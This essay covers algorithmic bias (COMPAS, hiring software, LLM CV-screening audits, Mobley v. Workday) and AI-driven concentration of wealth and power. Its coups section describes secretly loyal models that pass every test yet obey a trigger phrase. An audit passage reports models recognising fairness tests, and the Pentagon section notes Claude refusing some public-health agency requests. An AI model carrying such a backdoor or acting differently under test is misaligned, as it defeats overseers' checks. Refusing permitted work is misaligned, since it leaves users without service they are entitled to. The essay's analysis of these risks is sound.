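COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, derives a score from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. When ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, investigated the software in 2016, Broward County in Florida mainly used the scores to decide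 whether to release defendants before trial.

ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked who had reoffended within two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The table covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Its first two rows come from dividing ProPublica's counts.

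| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the risk scores' errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk.

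Northpointe, later renamed equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its reply, *Response to ProPublica*, relies on two other standards. "Accuracy equity" means that the scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't about equally well in both groups. "Predictive parity" means that a given label carries about the same risk in both groups. ProPublica's own figures broadly support Northpointe on both standards. The scores put a random pair of defendants in the right order about 62% of the time in each group, and the last row of the table shows that defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at similar rates in both.

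The two sides were answering different questions. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to be labeled higher risk, which matters to a defendant facing that error. But the label was nearly as likely to be correct for one race as for another, which matters to a judge deciding whether to trust it.

The data have some weak points. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in nearly 4% of a sample it checked. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year sample, so the exact reoffending rates are somewhat uncertain. ProPublica also calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex, age group, criminal history and later record. That figure depends on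 how well those few facts capture the information in the 137 questions.

### Why both could be right

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. Her result uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend who nevertheless get a higher-risk label.
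- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who do reoffend who get a low-risk label.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those with a higher-risk label who reoffend.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from counting people:

1. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool gives a higher-risk label to a share 1−FNR of them, which makes pN × (1−FNR) correct labels.
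2. For every correct label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.6, for example, 60 correct labels come with 40 wrong ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong labels. Dividing by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool meets the judge's standard equally well in two groups: 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend (a PPV of 0.6). It also misses 35% of reoffenders in each group (an FNR of 0.35). The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in group A and 40% in group B. Each group has 1,200 people, so all the counts are whole numbers.

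| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, with a higher-risk label (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone with a higher-risk label | 650 | 520 |
| Wrong higher-risk labels | 260 | 208 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is much more likely to be wrongly labeled than such a person in group B, although the tool treats the two groups alike by two sensible measures: how often the label is right and what share of reoffenders the tool misses. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 29% would mean giving up one of those measures. If the label still has to be right 60% of the time, the tool must miss 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If the tool still misses only 35%, the label must be right 69% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, so a judge would have to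 read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, neither a tool nor a human judge can equalise all three measures.

### What the arithmetic excuses

Unequal false positive rates alone do not prove that Northpointe built race into its formula or that the scores overstate Black defendants' risk. Different base rates account for much of the gap in Broward County. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as before, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%, much closer to the 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the lower false negative rate among Black defendants, which a single cut-off also tends to produce when more people in one group have high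 scores.

But the equation takes the base rate as given, and here the base rate counts arrests rather than crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 40% and 30%. Software could predict these arrests equally well in both groups and satisfy Northpointe's standards, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Nobody can rule this out from arrest data alone. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised the same possibility in a 2013 study of another risk score.

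The result also doesn't determine how many errors a court must accept. ProPublica calculated that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. A more accurate tool could mislabel fewer people in both groups. The court also chooses the cut-off and what happens to people above it. A wrong label does little damage if it leads to a text message about a hearing, but someone kept in jail before trial because of one may lose their job. With a higher cut-off, fewer people would be wrongly rated high risk, but the groups would not be more equal. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

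COMPAS also did poorly by Northpointe's own standard when ProPublica compared women with men. About 48% of women labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men, so a judge who assumed the label meant the same risk for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Using the same formula for everyone can therefore cause bias. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

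Defendants could not check any of this themselves. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company kept the specific calculations secret as commercial property, which no theorem about error rates required it to do.

### How bias gets into hiring software

Employers never find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so they can't calculate their hiring software's false negative rate, and its mistakes are hard to detect. Bias can enter such software in at least four ways.

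The most familiar source of bias is past decisions. If a company trains software to pick out applicants who resemble the people it has hired, the software will reproduce the company's prejudices as well as its standards. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American lawsuit about hiring software, the plaintiffs allege that one of Workday's tools trains only on a company's current employees. They also allege that the tool can detect an employer's dislike of a protected group and recommend fewer applicants from that group.

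Deleting race, sex and age from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because other facts act as proxies for them. A graduation date reveals a person's approximate age, and a gap in employment may point to an illness or a new baby. Workday told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at protected traits. But a program that looks only at qualifications can still use a proxy if it treats an unbroken career as a qualification.

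Training data may also include far fewer examples from some groups than from others. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 5,000 past applications, of which 20 came from nurses who had qualified in Ghana. With so few examples, the model may rate Ghanaian qualifications erratically or rate anything unfamiliar as weak. This can happen even if the employer has no prejudice.

Developers also have to choose a target, which is what the software predicts. No database records who is a good employee, so they use a substitute such as a manager's rating or whether someone stayed for two years. If women leave a department because their manager treats them badly, software that predicts two-year stays will learn to score women lower. More data would not fix this, because the software would already be predicting a bad target correctly. Similarly, software may predict arrests correctly but be wrong about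 who commits crimes.

### Audits of language models that screen CVs

Economists have long tested employers for bias by sending out fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. Researchers can now run the same test on language models much faster, because they can submit thousands of applications without waiting for callbacks.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real American entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, acting as a hiring manager and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

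In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so the measured bias comes from the pairs where the answers differed. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a strict correction for testing many models at once. The researchers also tested 13 of the models for gender bias in the same way. The table gives the gaps for some of the models in percentage points.

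| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favours white names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think that developers' post-training may have pushed models from one bias to the other and later towards neutrality. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but the researchers did not test it. Their sample also includes only one model from 2023, so we cannot tell how typical that model was. They regard a preference for Black or female candidates as a failure of equal treatment rather than a correction of the earlier bias.

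In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) suspected that the form of the question might affect an audit's result more than the choice of model. Earlier audits had found bias in both directions, and in a study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

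None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons showed a clear racial difference after correction for multiple tests. In the hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers planted an artificial gap of 0.50 places in the triage rankings and recovered 0.48. They could not reliably recover gaps of 0.10 places or less, so they may have missed small biases.

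An applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any of the measured demographic effects. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places out of four. If an employer sorts applicants by surname, or lists its own staff's friends at the top, the same people benefit every time.

The models also usually recognised an obvious test. When all four candidates had identical applications, the models ranked them as tied and, when asked afterwards what the request was for, said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Because a simpler audit may only show that a model can recognise an audit, the researchers disguised their main ranking test by using applications of different quality and giving each race an equal share of the strong ones.

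A third test, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), produced results in the opposite direction from Gao and colleagues'. It covers six models that anyone can download and run, and varies the wording of the job advert. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as drive and independence, lowered female candidates' scores, and more communal wording partly reversed this. Coded language that hints at who is unwelcome lowered non-white candidates' scores much more. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates.

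These effects came mainly from an explicit label giving the candidate's group. Real CVs rarely contain one, so the effects may not be the same size in ordinary screening. The labels do not fully explain the disagreement with the other audits, since Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier research in which models gave more favorable responses to an explicit label than to indirect signs of race.

Together, the three audits suggest that names alone now make little difference to the newest models' results, usually a percentage point or less. Whether AI screening favours or harms a group depends on the model, the advert and how the candidate's identity comes across. The audits therefore don't support a general claim about any one group, and an employer needs to test the exact set-up it uses. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. None of the three audits discussed here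 tested for bias by age or disability, or tested the commercial software in the Workday case.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with disabilities. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using software from Workday, an American business-software firm, and that he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

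Workday argued that it only sells software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims alleged disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, even if no one intended it. Plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had backed Mobley at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

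In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval on 16 May 2025 for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The plaintiffs' allegations were largely enough to meet the low standard at this stage. Judge Lin reasoned that the question of whether the software disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gives to its recommendations. Workday objected that its software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation. Lin replied that influence on a decision was enough, so an applicant whom the software rated "low" might count as having been denied a recommendation.

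More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026. In June Lin also let most of the claims under California law go ahead, including a claim that the software filters people out using proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian Americans on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

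In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The law firm Duane Morris summarised the request in its *Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs' experts reported that Black applicants' rejection rates were more than 18 standard deviations from what equal treatment would produce, and women's more than 15. The plaintiffs also pointed to rejections that arrived overnight or at weekends, soon after people applied.

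A figure of 18 standard deviations practically rules out chance, but it does not measure how large the disparity is. If there were a million applicants in each group and employers rejected about 90% of them, a gap of only 0.8 percentage points would be 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 in each group, the gap would have to be nearly 8 points. The figure also does not show whether the software caused the disparity. The overnight rejections do not show this either, since an employer can automatically reject everyone without a required licence without using AI.

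In its response on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the new classes and break up the group of 15,000, arguing that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions. The case concerns three features. One matches a CV's skills to a job, another grades how well an application fits, and the third searches for past applicants to suggest. Workday says most customers never used the skills feature, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

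Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities. Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it counts against the idea that the software caused the plaintiffs' difficulties. But when almost every application fails at both kinds of employer, the software could halve someone's small chance of an interview without producing an obvious difference.

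As of December 2026, Lin is scheduled to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members can still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). However, Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs told the court the expense would make this unrealistic. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

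### When many employers use the same screener

Mobley's complaint is alarming because it involves so many employers. An applicant unfairly rejected by one company can try the next, but that does not help if the next company uses the same software and the software makes the same mistake.

As a simplified example, suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. Employers that share a screener all reject the same people, while the others make their mistakes independently. The table shows how many of 100,000 qualified applicants all ten would reject.

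| Employers sharing one screener | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 8 | 2,700 |
| 9 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 |

Every employer in the table has the same 30% rate of wrong rejections, so an audit of any one of them would give the same result in each row. The rows differ in who suffers the mistakes. Without a shared screener almost everyone gets through somewhere, but when all ten employers share one, 30,000 people are shut out of work they could do. If the mistakes fall more often on older or disabled people, those groups have much worse prospects across a whole labour market. This is how individual unfairness can become what Critch and Russell call societal-scale harm. Exclusion can also lead to more exclusion, as in their story of the arrest-predicting program. Every month without a job lengthens the gap on an applicant's CV, which the software may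 treat as a warning sign.

The table also shows how much the argument depends on market share. A few employers that judge independently are enough to save most applicants from being rejected everywhere. Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI or automation in hiring range from about one in four to seven in ten. The lower figure comes from an American association of personnel managers, cited in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), and the higher from HireVue, which sells hiring software, cited by ITPro. These organisations may use many different products. More than 11,500 organisations use some Workday software, but Workday says only 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed feature. If that is right, shared screening by these features cannot explain most of the plaintiffs' rejections. Shared screening could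 still matter in a town or profession where a few large employers all use the same tool.

Employers that use the same screening software will not necessarily make the same mistakes about an applicant. Software that compares a CV with a job advert may rate the same person "low" for one post and "strong" for another. Mistakes are more likely to recur across applications when they come from something that stays on the CV, such as an early graduation date or an employment gap. A long run of rejections can also happen by chance. If each application had a 2% chance of success, about one person in eight would fail 100 times in a row.

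### Human recruiters are biased too

Defenders of hiring software can fairly point out that people discriminate too. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more calls from employers than applicants with Black-sounding names. In a newer study of 108 large American companies, which Gao and colleagues used as the template for their own, the gap was 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse, with a gap of 2.12 points, but several newer models had gaps close to zero.

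Rejecting a tool for being imperfect makes no sense if the recruiters it replaces are worse. The same is true of judges, and ProPublica's figures do not show whether defendants in Broward County would have fared better without COMPAS. The comparison between models and recruiters is only rough. The models in these tests approve far more applicants than real employers do, and losing 1.6 points matters much more to someone whose chance of a call is 10% than to someone whose chance is 56%. Many companies also use software alongside recruiters instead of replacing them. A recruiter might then correct the software's mistakes or use its ranking as an excuse to follow an existing preference.

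The objection is weakest against the same-screener argument, which is more about how widely mistakes are shared than how common they are. Recruiters at different companies share some prejudices, so the first row of the table presents them too favorably. But they also differ in background, mood and taste, so an applicant whom one recruiter dislikes may appeal to another. A shared program could be less biased than the average recruiter and still leave more people rejected by every company they apply to.

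A shared program is also easier to test and correct than a collection of recruiters. Testers can give it 24,000 pairs of applications, and if they find a fault, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once. For now, this depends largely on the vendor, and applicants cannot run such a test themselves. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs dispute whether its testing was adequate.

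## Concentration of wealth and power

AI can concentrate both wealth and power. Wealth concentrates through ordinary buying and selling. If machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, without anyone having to break a law. Power concentrates when a few people can do what used to need the cooperation of many. A company whose software screens applicants for hundreds of employers has influence over a whole labour market, even if the software is perfectly fair. Each kind of concentration can lead to the other, since money buys influence and governments can seize property. But they don't have to occur together, since a country could have very unequal wealth and still have an army that obeys the law.

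### How income moves from workers to owners

Economists often describe production with this equation:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the economy's output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), and L is labour. α is the weight of capital in production, and ρ describes how easily capital can replace labour. If ρ is below 0, capital and labour are complements, so extra lorries, for example, are of little use without more drivers. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a fixed number of machines can always replace a worker.

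Suppose α = 1/3, L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and capital grows from 1 to 100 while the number of workers stays the same.

1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the sum in brackets is 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. Output is 4² = 16, up from 1.
2. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output. Here that is ⅔ × √Y, so the wage rises from 0.67 to 2.67.
3. Labour's share of income is the wage divided by output, because L is 1. It falls from 67% to 17%.

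| Capital | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 25 | 5.44 | 1.56 | 3.89 | 29% |
| 100 | 16.00 | 2.67 | 13.33 | 17% |

All workers still have jobs and earn four times as much, but income from capital has grown fortyfold. The effect on inequality depends on how widely capital is owned. Suppose 100 people all earn the same wage and ten of them own all the capital in equal parts. Each owner's income rises from six times that of someone who only works to 51 times. If all 100 people owned equal parts of the capital, their incomes would be equal.

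The result also depends heavily on ρ. This table shows what happens when capital grows from 1 to 100 in three cases.

| Relation between capital and labour | Output at the end | Change in the wage | Labour's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 1.5 | 2.2 times as high | 99.5% |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 16 | 4 times as high | 17% |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 34 | None | 2% |

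If machines and workers are complements, owners earn hardly any income from their capital even when they have a hundred times as much of it, because workers are scarce and can claim nearly all the income. The wage never rises if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because employers won't pay a worker more than the cost of machines that could do the same job.

Wages do not fall in any of these cases, because α stays fixed. A new technology can also raise α by letting machines take over tasks that people used to do. Workers can then earn less even while the economy grows fast. For example, if capital is 4 and α rises from 1/3 to 2/3, output rises from 1.78 to 2.78 while the wage falls from 0.89 to 0.56.

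### The debate over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started an argument about this mechanism at the end of 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They revisited Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute strongly or a shock such as a large war intervenes. Piketty reasoned that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements, meaning that capital such as a hammer loses value when there are not enough workers to use it.

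The equation leads to the same conclusion. When capital and labour are complements, the return on each unit of capital falls from 0.33 to less than 0.0001 as capital grows from 1 to 100, so there is soon no point in saving more. With ρ = 0.5, the return falls only to 0.13 over the same range, and it never goes below 0.11 however much the owners accumulate. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discussed how full automation would turn capital and labour into substitutes of this kind. In his own summary, printed above the essay he wrote with Trammell, Patel predicts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control "all the galaxies".

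According to Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the essay claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that, if it does, a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. He found that the discussion conflated several separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

Both of these can change the outcome. For example, when ρ is 0.5 and owners save everything they earn, the result depends on how fast capital wears out. If a tenth of it wears out each year, the return always covers the cost of replacement, so capital grows without limit and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If a fifth wears out each year, capital stops growing at 6.25 and labour keeps 44% of income. The rate matters in practice for an economy that runs on AI, because computer chips go out of date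 much faster than buildings do.

If the tax led owners to hold 50 units of capital instead of 100, then with ρ = 0.5 the wage would fall by 24%, and workers would bear part of the burden unless the government passed the revenue on to them. If capital and labor were perfect substitutes, the wage would not change. The case for taxing capital is therefore strongest in the future that Trammell and Patel fear most. They want the tax to be global, which makes sense because owners can move capital to countries that don't tax it, but almost every government would have to agree. Another possible remedy is public ownership through a state fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays citizens from the profits, though whoever ran the fund would gain a lot of power.

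In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complained that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, and that some of the assumptions are false or even absurd. One easily overlooked assumption is that property rights will survive. An investor's descendants can own a galaxy only if someone enforces their claim, and if AI systems do the enforcing, the owners need to control those systems. The literature on gradual disempowerment suggests that even owners might lose their influence.

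Current figures cannot settle the argument, because no economy is close to full automation. Steady employment would not show that income is staying with workers, since labour's share of income falls by three-quarters in the first table without a single lost job. Nor would layoffs in one trade show that income is moving away from workers, since those laid off may find work elsewhere. The most relevant figure is labour's share across the whole economy. Trammell also discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, as it would be if machines built more machines with little human help. For now, building a data centre takes electricians and construction workers, so growth in computing capacity creates some work as well as replacing some.

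Investors expect large profits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, more than any company had previously raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day. Share prices reflect expectations, so this is weak evidence that income has already moved from workers to owners. Trammell argues that wealth is already concentrating through the "privatisation of returns". A listing partly reverses that privatisation by letting pension funds and small savers buy shares, although early investors keep the gains they made before it.

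### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators today rely on others to stay in power, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. A president who tries to close parliament by force will fail if enough officers, soldiers and payroll clerks refuse to help. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this protection.

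Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, previously studied mostly how quickly AI might improve, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He and his colleagues are concerned about AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup with it, and that established democracies are not immune. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names three risk factors.

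The most straightforward way to concentrate power is with an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. If drones and software agents replace the officers, soldiers and clerks, and all of them obey that leader, nobody is left to refuse orders. The leader need not hide the replacements, since the government could present each one as a way to save money or protect soldiers, and might sincerely believe it.

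Secret loyalty is harder to notice, partly because neural networks are opaque. Suppose the head of an AI company has a model trained to behave normally in every test but to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase. An army, the police and the tax office then install the model. One act of sabotage could reach every institution that uses a copy, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit each accomplice separately.

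The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two forms: one AI project may be far ahead of the others, or access may be concentrated within a leading project. In the second case, a few executives might use a new model to plan cyberattacks before most of their staff knew what it could do.

Using AI to automate even part of an army could make a coup much easier, because a plotter would need help from fewer people. Suppose each person whose help is needed has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plan, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the plan has less than a 1% chance of going undiscovered. With ten, the chance is about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real conspirators influence one another and choose whom to approach.

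No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. The historical premise, that rulers depend on cooperation, is much better established than the technical premise, that such systems would let them do without the people who repair drones and run power stations.

### Competition, open models and the law

Competition between AI companies makes exclusive access harder to get. The main American developers are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese companies at six to 12 months, according to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*. A coup plotter with a three-month lead would face rivals with almost equally good AI. This objection holds as long as leads stay short, but they might grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading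 company could then use its advantage to pull further ahead. Competition also does little about the other two risk factors, since a president could still supply a loyal army with drones from several competing companies.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread capabilities even more widely. They would help journalists and opposition parties keep up with a government's abilities in surveillance or persuasion. But running AI on a large scale takes a lot of computing power, so a citizen with a laptop could not match an army using the same model.

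Coups are already illegal, and a law could require every military AI system to reject unlawful orders. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse such orders. The refusal would have to be built into the systems themselves, because a court ruling would come too late if drones had already carried out a coup. Whoever decided which orders count as unlawful would also gain considerable power.

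One participant in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that a plotter who used AI to seize a country might not keep power for long. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it, which a misaligned system could exploit. If that is right, a human coup may be the first stage of a loss of control over AI.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

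In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, these questions became part of a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out many of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance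 and autonomous warfare.

The dates below come from Lin's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
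| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic brings cases in California and Washington |
| 27 August | Lin rules mostly for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington rules for the department, 2–1 |
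| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth's ultimatum threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile. The department also acted inconsistently afterwards. The morning after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

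Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these wider penalties. She permanently blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

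Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the Washington court could review that decision. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not require hostile intent because this law covers risks from "any person". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage". He found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

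The two courts' findings about how much control Anthropic has over Claude are compatible, though the courts seem to disagree. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Katsas was concerned with what the company could put into a model before delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The appeals court still counted such refusals against the company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

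The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November 2026. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, Vincent (2026) reported that seventeen former officials from both parties supported Anthropic and warned that the ruling threatened "all defense contractors".

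Until the court decides otherwise, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government may still use Claude. On 3 December, Anthropic and other companies met White House officials about a voluntary accord on AI safety.

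### Whether a company or a government should set the limits

The government argues mainly on democratic grounds. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". The 2023 pause letter used almost the same phrase to argue for restraint. In April, according to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

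Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, it is a strong practical objection, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

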